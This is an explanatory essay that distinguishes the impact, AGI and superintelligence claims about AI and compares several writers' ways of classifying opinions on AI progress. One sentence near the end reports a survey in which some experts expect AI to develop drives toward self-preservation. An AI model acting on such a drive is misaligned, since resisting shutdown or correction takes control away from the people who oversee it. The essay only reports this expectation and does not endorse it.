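# Three positions on AI progress: doubting its impact, accepting human-level AI, and accepting superintelligence

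## Three questions about AI and the terms they use

Debates about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) center on three questions: whether AI has large effects on the world, whether AI as capable as a human is near, and whether AI far beyond human ability will follow. A person can answer yes to one and no to the next, but in ordinary conversation people rarely say which question they are answering.

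Three people could say "AI is overhyped" and mean different things. A teacher who has tried a few chatbots and seen made-up facts in their answers might mean that they are useless. A roboticist who uses AI every day and would hate to give it up might mean that a machine as broadly competent as a person is decades away. A software engineer who expects such a machine within five years might doubt that machines will then far surpass people.

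They agree on very little except the sentence. The roboticist relies on AI tools at work and thinks the teacher is wrong about them. The engineer thinks the roboticist is wrong by decades. The teacher thinks the engineer's forecast is part of the hype. Suppose that half the accountants in their city lost their jobs next year to software that did the accounts well. The teacher would be astonished and the roboticist would be surprised, but the engineer would say that she had expected something like it.

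### The three claims

The disagreement is easier to follow with a name for each thing that a speaker may accept or reject:

- The impact claim: AI has, or soon will have, large effects on work, the economy and society.
- The AGI claim: AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work exists or is near, where "near" commonly means within about ten years. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)
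- The superintelligence claim: AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks will follow human-level AI.

The engineer accepts the impact and AGI claims but rejects the superintelligence claim. The roboticist accepts the impact claim and rejects the AGI claim. He may well accept the superintelligence claim too, because it concerns what happens after human-level AI, regardless of when that arrives. The teacher surely rejects the AGI claim, but she could think chatbots are useless and still accept the impact claim, because the effects on work would be large if employers bought useless software and dismissed staff because of it.

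Actual writers fit these roles only roughly. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, writes as a critic of the technology industry and calls AGI "a meta marketing term". That puts him somewhere near the teacher, although rejecting the term doesn't settle how useful the software is. Jasmine Sun writes in *agi (disambiguation)* that she came to think AI "really matters" after two years of trying to ignore such talk in San Francisco. She therefore accepts the claim about impact, but she questions whether the claim about AGI is well posed, because she doubts that AGI is a definite milestone. She also thinks a runaway takeoff in machine intelligence is improbable, though she describes that opinion as weakly held.

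### Working definitions

AGI is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition requires breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is narrow AI. The word "cognitive" excludes physical skill. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) leave out motor ability and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. The researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002 onwards, as Sun recounts. Goertzel wanted a book title and a way to distinguish the subject from work on narrow systems. Competing definitions set different standards for AGI, which is partly why Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, could say in March 2026 that it had arrived when researchers had concluded in recent papers that it had not, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says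 'We've achieved AGI'*.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. It covers the same range of tasks as AGI, but compares the AI with the best people in each field and requires a large margin. An AI that outdoes every living mathematician but is mediocre at managing a building project would not qualify. A superintelligence need not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), who expects superintelligence, writes in *The Three AI Pills* that it is a common error to equate superintelligence with omnipotence and then reject it because omnipotence is impossible.

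Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. It is a process, whereas AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. AI research is a loop in which someone has an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment, reads the results and picks the next idea. Software has helped with parts of this loop for some time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists generating code, designing experiments and producing training data as existing contributions. It reserves the term RSI for systems that can automate all or nearly all of the loop. The idea is old. Sun finds it among the topics of the Dartmouth summer project on AI, which John McCarthy launched in 1955.

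The definition of RSI doesn't require progress to speed up. Each generation of AI might build a better successor but take as long to do it as the last one did, or longer, if the remaining problems get harder. People who expect each generation to take less time than the last are predicting an intelligence explosion, which requires a further argument.

### Capability, timing, effect and value

A statement about AI may concern what systems can do (capability), when they will do more (timing), what difference this makes to the world (effect), or whether that difference is good or bad (value). People often combine several of these. The introduction to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025) with the journalist Max Read mentions the "alarming news that world-changing artificial intelligence is coming very soon". "Alarming" expresses a value judgement, "world-changing" describes an effect,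 "very soon" gives the timing, and what the artificial intelligence could do is a question of capability. A reader might accept any one of the four and dispute the others.

Examples from law show how these questions differ. "This system drafts a lease as well as a junior lawyer" is a claim about capability, and a blind comparison of leases could test it. "By 2029 it will negotiate a merger" adds a date to a claim about capability. "Law firms will hire half as many juniors" is about effect, which depends on liability rules, what clients will accept and how firms set their fees, as well as on the software. "That would be a loss, because nobody would learn the profession" is about value, which a comparison of leases can't directly test.

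Capability is the most measurable of the four, but a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without written instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone asking what the model "can do" therefore has to decide whether to count the surrounding software.

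The gap between capability and effect matters most for the debate because it can make compatible forecasts look contradictory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to have a measurable effect on productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. How long the stages take is also disputed. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will face the same delays as earlier technologies, partly because capable AI might speed its own deployment.

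Wegner (2026), in *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*, quotes an exchange in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks that AI models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, agrees. He calls it one of the "very confusing things" about current models that they do well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. This could mean that the tests overstate the models' abilities or that businesses are slow to adopt them, and the observation alone is not enough to tell which.

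Some definitions of AGI seem to describe a level of ability but also require an effect. According to *The Myth of AGI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a test of whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Under that test, a highly capable system that sold poorly would not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, say that their measure concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that it does not directly predict automation. The working definition above also leaves out economic effects, so a person can accept it and still believe that AGI exists and not much has changed yet.

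Whether AI is good or bad is also a separate question from the others. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI never improved again, it would still change the world as much as the internet did, mostly for the better. He also thinks that much more advanced AI could kill everyone. These views are consistent because they concern AI with different capabilities. Someone else could share all his forecasts and welcome the outcome. Hating what AI is doing to schools or illustrators is not a reason to think it works badly.

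### Where AI stands in December 2026

Several things that people could reasonably doubt two years ago are no longer in dispute. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. In the same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that people still debate whether AI could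 make mathematical breakthroughs by itself, a question he regards as long settled. More than a billion people use AI, and OpenAI (September 2026) alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. People can still disagree about whether such systems amount to AGI, how much they change the economy, and what comes next.

### "Feel the AGI" and "AGI-pilled"

Two pieces of slang recur in these debates, and both refer to conviction more than to technology.

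"Feel the AGI" comes from OpenAI. According to the essay in Tech Policy Press, Sutskever would lead chants of the phrase around the office while he was chief scientist there. To feel the AGI is to sense that it is really coming, rather than just accept that it is possible in theory. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) draws on published excerpts from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. It reports that in 2023 Sutskever told his team they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, because he expected governments to covet the technology. He added that entering it would be optional. One researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". Sutskever did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. "Feel the AGI" became a catchword outside the company, and Sun at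 first heard it as one of several "vague mantras" that put her off the subject.

"AGI-pilled" has a longer history. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), the hero swallows a red pill and discovers that the world he knew is a simulation. Internet users, many of them on the political right, began using "redpilled" to describe someone who had seen through a supposed illusion. Wiktionary's entry for *-pilled* traces the suffix to the message board 4chan and defines it as marking dedication to something or a heightened awareness of it. One of its examples is "breadpilled", for a convert to the anarchist classic *The Conquest of Bread*. Similarly, an AGI-pilled person has taken the prospect of AGI seriously and let it change how they see the future.

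Writers use "AGI-pilled" for beliefs of different strengths. Sun, who prepared for her essay by asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know", says that the AGI-pilled expect machines more cognitively capable than humans, and soon. Mowshowitz uses the word for the weaker belief that AI will be able to do a lot more than it does now. He reserves "ASI-pilled" for people who expect AI to outdo humans at approximately everything within their natural lifetimes. Many of the people Sun calls AGI-pilled would be ASI-pilled by his definition. Someone who claims the label "AGI-pilled" therefore takes AI progress seriously, but may or may not accept the superintelligence claim.

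The metaphor is also loaded. In the film the pill reveals the truth, so when Mowshowitz calls most of the public "unpilled", he implies that they are missing something real. Doubters have no reason to accept that description. Monroe objects in turn that people apply the label "anti AI" loosely and pejoratively to critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. He himself calls the other side's enthusiasm "boosterism".

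## Ways of sorting the positions, and whether they form a ladder

The simplest way to sort opinions about AI is on a ladder of how seriously people take it, from those who think it is a toy to those who expect it to outdo everyone at almost everything. The slang of pills fits this ordering because a person can take one pill and then another. Other writers sort the same people by what they fear or by how fast they expect change, and the results differ.

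### Three pills, four positions

*The Three AI Pills* (Mowshowitz, August 2026) sorts people by how many of three ideas they take seriously. The "AI pill" is that AI exists and has its current abilities. The "AGI pill" is that it will do a lot more, and the "ASI pill" is that it will do approximately everything better than you within our natural lifetimes. Each idea includes the one before, so a person can accept none of them, the first, the first two or all three. Mowshowitz accepts all three.

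Mowshowitz recognises people who have taken none by their complaints about AI. A chatbot once sent them to a closed shop or got the number of pizzas wrong, and they concluded that it was worthless. They have used ChatGPT for trivial tasks, remember its failings from years ago, and haven't heard of coding agents. He thinks most people are in this group.

Someone who has taken only the first pill sees that AI is useful but treats its present limits as permanent. They point to a detail that a model gets wrong and assume nobody will fix it, or call AI too expensive for some job without allowing for falling prices. Mowshowitz puts most economists and most government workers at or below this point.

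For Mowshowitz, the sign of the AGI-only position is a belief that daily life will stay much as it is now, in the loose sense that life in 1926 was not so different from life in 2026. A person can believe this and still expect AI to do most digital work, many jobs to disappear and economic growth to speed up. They usually don't accept superintelligence because they believe in bottlenecks, or in a low ceiling on what extra intelligence can achieve, which Mowshowitz calls "Intelligence Denialism". An ASI-pilled person expects no such limits. They think that if AI takes your job and you retrain, it will take the new job too, unless the work requires a literal human.

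Mowshowitz calls the last two positions reasonable and the first two unreasonable. He thinks the AGI-only position is wrong but coherent, and adds that treating it as unreasonable would not be "productive", so his verdict is partly about how to conduct the argument. He also sets conditions for people who stop at AGI. They should face the consequences of what they do expect, and write down what would change their minds, such as the least impressive thing they think AI will never do. The evidence that would move him toward their view is a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns, and last year's model no longer feeling so far behind. He thinks accepting AGI is enough to justify most policy measures under serious consideration in August 2026, such as more safety testing and auditing. Accepting ASI adds a case for measures with real drawbacks, such as an international pause.

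Mowshowitz's case against the first two positions is strong. Anyone can check what AI already does, and there is little reason to predict that it will stop improving today. But taking his second pill, the AGI pill, requires believing very little. AI could learn to do many new things and still be unable to do what an office worker does in an ordinary month, such as learning a firm's habits on the job and remembering them. A person who expects this has taken the AGI pill but rejects the AGI claim. His argument therefore doesn't make it unreasonable to doubt that AGI is near.

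A reader's comment below the essay describes a position that doesn't fit on the ladder, because the ladder ranks people by how much they expect AI to be able to do, and the comment is about which things. The commenter expects AI to be superhuman where a computer can generate training data by brute force, as it can in formal systems such as mathematics and code. Almost everywhere else, the commenter thinks, data is scarce and progress will stay slow. Someone who believes this would agree with the ASI-pilled about theorem-proving but expect much less of AI at running a hospital ward.

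The past year gives the objection some support. AI's most spectacular results have come in mathematics and software, where results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI agents' papers. The gap would shrink, though, if developers found a good way to train models on work that is hard to grade.

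### Sorting by fear, hope and confidence in the technology

A ladder of capability also leaves out people's worries, which are often the first thing they mention. Adam David Long (2023), in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts people by their worries into three clusters. "Realists", or "pragmatists", worry about what powerful people will do with AI. "Doomers" worry that AI will end the world. "Boosters" worry that panic and overregulation will deprive humanity of the benefits. Among the realists, Timnit Gebru and the scholar Kate Crawford worry about large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about China.

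Which of the three groups agree depends on the question. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters agree that human extinction should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers, unlike realists, think something like AGI is likely within five years.

Long uses this to explain a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates, on whether AI poses an existential threat. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. The debate had only two sides, so LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team, but Long at first found it hard to fit their arguments together. LeCun spoke of AI's vast potential and treated its dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell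 doubted that AI could reach a threatening stage in the near term, and wanted people to focus on job losses and disinformation.

Commenters on Long's post objected that people's views don't cluster so neatly. One argued that the most important missing group is the leaders of the big AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who warn that AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. Another complained that calling one side "realist" assumes that it is right. Long accepted much of this and replied that the post should have distinguished more clearly between describing positions and people.

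Morris (2026), in *VET*, keeps the hopes and fears but adds a separate judgement about how well AI works. She rates a piece of writing on three scales: valence (is AI good or bad?), effectiveness (how capable and reliable is it?) and trajectory (how fast will the technology, its adoption and its effects move?). Four common narratives then emerge, for which she has her own labels:

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples that Morris gives |
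|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hype" | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| "Doom" | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom |
| "Denial" | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, Gary Marcus |
| "Normalcy" | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Rodney Brooks |

The first two rows differ only in whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Amodei, in his essay about AI curing diseases, and Yudkowsky, in his book about AI killing everyone, agree on much of what the technology will be able to do. They are close together on a ladder that ranks people by how capable they expect AI to become, which is surprising to anyone who has only heard them argue about whether to build it.

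The labels are less reliable than the scales. Morris summarises "Normalcy" as the view that AI will not radically disrupt society, so nobody needs to take drastic action to prepare. Five months later Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani, said that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change" and that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Some of this may be a change of emphasis since the 2025 essay that Morris cites, but her description no longer fits two of the people she chose to illustrate it.

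### Sorting by obstacles, scale and speed

Kapoor and colleagues sort views on AI using a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take "downstream bottlenecks", the slow human and organisational steps between a capable system and its effects on society.

Kapoor and colleagues put "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles, in the top left corner, high on potential and low on bottlenecks. Many chief executives of AI companies express this view. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too, and want to slow AI's progress because they also assume that capability decides everything. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and insist that AI fit around them are in the bottom right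 corner. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the top right, high on both, and complain that few others are there.

In their medical example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Someone in the opposite corner replies that clinical trials take years, and thinks that settles the question. A person in the top right corner agrees that trials take years but asks whether they could be made faster.

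Unlike a ladder, two axes let a person be high on one without being lower on the other. Someone who talks about regulators and hospital procurement might be as impressed by AI as anyone, and the chart can show this, whereas a ladder makes them look as if they haven't grasped how good AI will be. However, the chart doesn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence, so two people high on its vertical axis might disagree about whether AI will ever greatly surpass the best scientists.

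People also reveal their position by the historical comparison they choose. Some compare AI to electricity, the internet or the smartphone, technologies that led to new products and companies. Others compare it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The industrial revolution raised economic growth from near zero to a few percent a year, which changed how everyone lived. A third group compares it to the appearance of human beings, the first general intelligences on the planet. These comparisons work well in conversation because they need no technical vocabulary, but they describe only the size of the change, not its date or cause. Someone could expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without ever reaching human level, or expect AGI but think its effects will resemble those of the internet. The comparison to electricity is also ambiguous, because some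 people use it to mean "just another technology" while others have in mind the decades spent rebuilding factories and cities.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accounts for speed in what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", which consists of three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will accelerate dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

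Williams separates the direction of each claim from its speed or scale. Someone can agree that AI will increasingly do AI research but deny that it will do most of it by 2030. They can also agree that machines will surpass people but expect the superiority to be patchy, or smaller than enthusiasts imagine. Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and Narayanan among its adherents. He argues that the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale of the claims, not their direction.

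That conclusion depends partly on how Williams picks his sceptics. He counts sceptics as responsible only if they don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce, which excludes most people who would dispute the direction. Agreement about direction also means little without a date. Someone who expects machines to overtake humans in 2300 agrees with Yudkowsky about the direction, but would be right to ignore him when choosing a career. Still, the split captures something that the pills do not. The roboticist who relies on AI every day and thinks AGI is decades away doesn't dispute the direction at all.

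LeCun's position depends on how the experts are sorted. Long counts him as a booster, and says that boosters think something like AGI is a real possibility within a few years. Sarma and colleagues, who sort experts by what they think it will take to reach AGI, put him among "paradigm shift advocates", because he argues that large language models are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different design. They also quote his remark from October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer. That forecast puts him near the ten-year line that separates accepting the AGI claim from rejecting it.

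Mowshowitz, Williams, and Kapoor and colleagues all give themselves a favourable place in their own schemes. Mowshowitz is on the top rung, Williams is among the responsible, and Kapoor and colleagues are in the under-populated corner, in a post that announces a new research organisation to fill it. A reader can use the distinctions without agreeing that these are the best positions to hold.

### Eight combinations

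The three claims about impact, AGI and superintelligence form a ladder only if anyone who accepts a higher claim must also accept those below it. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and a ladder permits four of them: no to everything, yes to impact only, yes to impact and AGI, and yes to all three. If any of the other four makes sense, the claims do not form a ladder.

A set of answers is consistent if someone can describe a world in which all of them are right. Accepting superintelligence does not commit a person to any date for AGI.

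| Impact | AGI | Superintelligence | A world in which these answers are right | Nearest holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | AGI comes soon, far better AI follows, and life changes greatly | Mowshowitz |
| Yes | Yes | No | AGI comes soon and changes a great deal, but AI levels off near the best humans | The AGI-only thinkers whom Mowshowitz describes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Today's kind of AI remakes many jobs; AGI takes decades, then far better AI follows | Robin Hanson, roughly |
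| Yes | No | No | AI spreads widely, for good or ill, and never matches human breadth | Bender and Hanna |
| No | Yes | Yes | Extraordinary systems exist, but little of what they can do gets out of the laboratory for years | Nobody consistently |
| No | Yes | No | AGI arrives and levels off, and law, cost and habit keep it out of most workplaces for years | Some "economic skeptics" |
| No | No | Yes | AI stays marginal for decades, then AGI arrives and far better AI follows | No obvious example |
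| No | No | No | Chatbots turn out to be a fad | Some of those whom Mowshowitz calls "unpilled" |

None of the eight combinations contradicts itself, though some require more additional assumptions than others. The hardest to defend rejects impact but accepts both AGI and superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe how it could come about, with capabilities advancing rapidly inside laboratories while the economy stays the same. This seems unlikely to last long, because the owners of such a system would have strong reasons to use it. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has said in various forms that life will not change much after the singularity, the point at which AI progress accelerates out of control. Altman has also predicted extraordinary abundance from AI, so the remark isn't enough to show that he holds this position. Mowshowitz dismisses it as an attempt to reassure an audience.

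A reader's comment on the pills essay suggests a less strained argument. Perhaps intelligence is like the roundness of a ball, which can always be increased but after a certain point no longer improves any game. If so, AI could greatly exceed the best humans on every test and the extra intelligence would make little difference. Even then, large quantities of human-level AI might have large effects, so the comparison only partly supports doubting AI's impact.

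Bender and the sociologist Hanna argue that AI is ineffective and expect harm from adopting it too quickly. These claims are compatible, because a welfare office that buys a poor system for detecting fraud will still cut off people's benefits. People often think the combination is confused, however, and Morris remarks that arguments like theirs appear to conflict.

The economist Robin Hanson fits less closely. A commenter on Long's post says he thinks some sort of AI will eventually be enormously important, and that its near-term effects will be significant but smaller than most participants in the debate expect. That is close to yes, no, yes, if "enormously important" includes far surpassing humans.

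Other writers answer only two of the questions clearly. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI and, as the title indicates, expects the attempt to cause harm. He therefore accepts some impact and rejects superintelligence, at least from these companies, but this doesn't settle whether he thinks human-level AI is near. Some people, like Jasmine Sun, doubt that the question is well formed. Morris reports that Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly sceptical about whether AGI and superintelligence are meaningful terms. A table of yes and no answers has no place for this response, which differs from a no.

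The three claims do not form a ladder, because AI can have a large impact without AGI, meaning a machine that can do nearly everything a person can. Morris points to substantial layoffs at some software companies that are relying more on AI coding tools, and to slower hiring for junior programming jobs. She also cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back because the model found so many critical security flaws in software. Similarly, a system that could only drive would put many drivers out of work.

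Accepting AGI does not settle the question of impact either. Some of the "economic skeptics" in Sarma and colleagues' scheme expect AGI early but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. The study calls the skeptics' disagreement with other experts "a distinct dimension", and it separates three points of dispute that correspond closely to the three claims: whether present methods can reach AGI, how quickly capable AI spreads through the economy, and how quickly capabilities rise after human level. Self-driving cars illustrate the second point. Morris notes that robotaxis have better safety records than human drivers, but that public distrust, regulation and infrastructure have made their large-scale rollout much slower than people first predicted.

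Mowshowitz's pills, by contrast, form a ladder because all three concern capability. What AI can do now is part of what it will be able to do later, and "a lot more" is part of "approximately everything". But the pills differ from the three claims. His third pill allows a natural lifetime for its prediction to come true, so a thirty-year-old who expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2060 accepts it but rejects the claim that AGI is near.

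A ladder may still describe many people tolerably well. The clearest named examples in the table, Mowshowitz and the pair of Bender and Hanna, hold combinations of views that a ladder allows, and the combinations it rules out mostly have loosely fitting examples or none. Logically separate beliefs often occur together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of strongly correlated beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who inclined to the second tended both to expect AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and to think it important to address catastrophic risk. These clusters concern control more than capability or impact, so they don't confirm the ladder, but they make it unsurprising that a person's answer to one question about AI helps to predict their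 answer to another.

### Probabilities behind the labels

Yes and no are also crude answers to questions about the future. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 0.7 probability of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, gives superintelligence a 0.5 probability of arriving within the following ten years. Her probability for both is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

She also gives a 0.35 probability that AGI arrives by 2035 but superintelligence does not follow within ten years, and a 0.3 probability that AGI does not arrive by 2035. Her expectations are split almost evenly between three very different futures. She would say yes if asked whether AGI is near, but no if asked whether she expects AGI by 2035 and superintelligence within ten years after that. Those answers would get her classified as AGI-only, although she considers the superintelligence outcome exactly as likely as the AGI-only one.

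Her probability of superintelligence by 2045 could be higher than 0.35, because the 0.3 also includes futures in which it arrives by then, such as one with AGI in 2038 and superintelligence in 2043.

One of her colleagues gives a probability of 0.72 to AGI by 2035 and 0.71 to superintelligence within ten years of it, which multiply to 0.51. Another gives 0.70 and 0.68, which multiply to 0.48. If being ASI-pilled means thinking it more likely than not that both will happen, the first colleague is ASI-pilled and the second is AGI-only, though their estimates barely differ. A third colleague, who gives 0.55 and 0.05, or about 0.03 for both, is also AGI-only, even though the second colleague's estimate is more than fifteen times as high as his.

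The second colleague thinks AGI by 2035 is likely and that superintelligence would be likely to follow, so he accepts both claims. But he also thinks it slightly more likely than not that the two won't both happen on that schedule. His camp in a survey would therefore depend on whether the questions covered the claims separately or jointly.

The forecaster's probability of large economic effects is a sum over futures with and without AGI, not one more factor to multiply. Say she gives 0.9 to large effects by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2035, and 0.6 if it doesn't. With a 0.7 probability of AGI by 2035, her overall probability of large effects is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.81. Futures without AGI by 2035 contribute 0.18 of that total, because the impact claim can hold without the AGI claim.

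An older ladder, the scale of "future shock levels" that Yudkowsky proposed in 1999, attracted the same criticism. It ranks people by how radical a technology they can contemplate with "calm acceptance", as Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* puts it. According to the institute, you have probably found your level when lower ones seem boring and higher ones seem flaky.

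The essay *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* argues that shock levels exist because people picture a single future instead of a range of them. Its example is two futurists considering molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. The ignorant one gives each a 20% chance within a century. The knowledgeable one gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average, so they anticipate equally radical futures. But when asked to describe the most likely future, each leaves out everything below 50%. The ignorant futurist describes a world with none of the four technologies, and the knowledgeable one describes a world with molecular manufacturing, which puts them three shock levels apart.

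The essay makes an exception for the top level, which concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than of several combined. Commenters objected more broadly that the scale was about comfort, not belief. One compared it to standing at a cliff edge every day for a month, which reduces fear without changing the estimate of the drop.

Mowshowitz's pills have the same ambiguity. He introduces them as things a person takes "seriously", but later describes the third as the understanding that AI is "on pace" to do approximately everything better than you. The forecaster with 0.35 surely takes superintelligence seriously. Williams would want her to, since he argues that even sceptics should let the chance of being wrong weigh heavily in collective decisions. But she doesn't think AI is on pace for it by the date in question, so she has taken the third pill only under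 the first description.

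## Doubts that AI works or matters

People who take AI seriously often put everyone who calls it a con, a disappointment, a bubble or a disgrace in the same camp. Those words can stand for four different views:

- AI systems do not do what their makers claim.
- The systems work, but they add little to the economy.
- Investors are paying more for AI than it will earn them.
- People should refuse to use AI because of how companies build it and what they do with it.

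Only the view that AI is a con requires a low opinion of the software. People who think AI adds little to the economy reject the claim about its impact, but they may still be impressed by what it can do. The bubble view and the moral view are not about capability.

### Bubbles and refusals

A bubble is a gap between what investors pay for something and what it later earns. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, even though the trains kept running. The same could happen with AI if competition pushed the price of using a model down to the cost of running it. Customers would then get most of the benefit and data centre owners very little. In a Substack discussion, rkto grants that the software company Salesforce has "real usage" of its AI products, but points out that its shares have fallen 33% in a year. The same discussion suggests that $725 billion of planned spending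 by the largest cloud companies is based on users' mistaken feeling that AI speeds them up. That claim is about whether AI works, but there could be a bubble even if it does.

People can also refuse to use AI on moral grounds without doubting that it works, just as they can refuse to wear fur without denying that it is warm. The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney reject "responsible" use as an untenable middle ground. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), they say they are criticising the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in thrall to those companies, not the ethics of individual users. Bender has described the harms elsewhere: pirated books in the training data, badly paid workers who label it, the energy and water that data centres use, and surveillance. Some of these objections would get stronger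 if the technology improved, since facial recognition that never made a mistake would be a better tool for a police state.

In practice the same people often hold several of these views. Bender and Muldowney, for example, ask journalists two questions that need separate answers: whether the results of an AI tool outweigh the ethical problems of using it, and what evidence they have that it works as advertised.

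### Bender's argument, premise by premise

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". The models string words together according to how likely they are to occur together, the paper argued, without any reference to what the words mean. Sam Altman replied on Twitter the following year that he was a stochastic parrot too, "and so r u". The fullest recent version of the argument is an encyclopedia article that Bender finished in January 2026. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that no technology sold under that name lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" about it. Her case that the systems don't do what people say has four premises:

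1. "Artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies.
2. Language models manipulate only the form of language, not its meaning.
3. People instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent text, so they overrate systems that produce it.
4. The evidence offered for AI's capabilities is poor.

The premise about the name is that "AI" covers separate systems, each built for its own purpose, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or recommend films. Success in one is therefore no evidence about another. Bender and Muldowney use this argument to answer people who ask how anyone can oppose AI when it has produced some scientific result. They reply that press coverage usually obscures which technology the researchers used and how they used it.

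This is partly fair, but it fits language models badly because a single model now does many unrelated tasks. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People who do those jobs supplied over 17,000 evaluations. Performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks, even though nobody had built a separate system for each one.

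The premise about form is the best known. Bender illustrates it with a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the protestors. A translator into French has to know which, because the pronoun's gender depends on it. Bender grants that a system can often get this right from patterns in text, but she says that the general case requires understanding the text and knowing about the social world.

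Her argument needs that last step because language models that understood nothing would still be useful for any task they could do without understanding. The premise about form therefore limits what AI can do only if some important tasks require more than form. We can find out by testing the models on problems whose answers are not in the training text.

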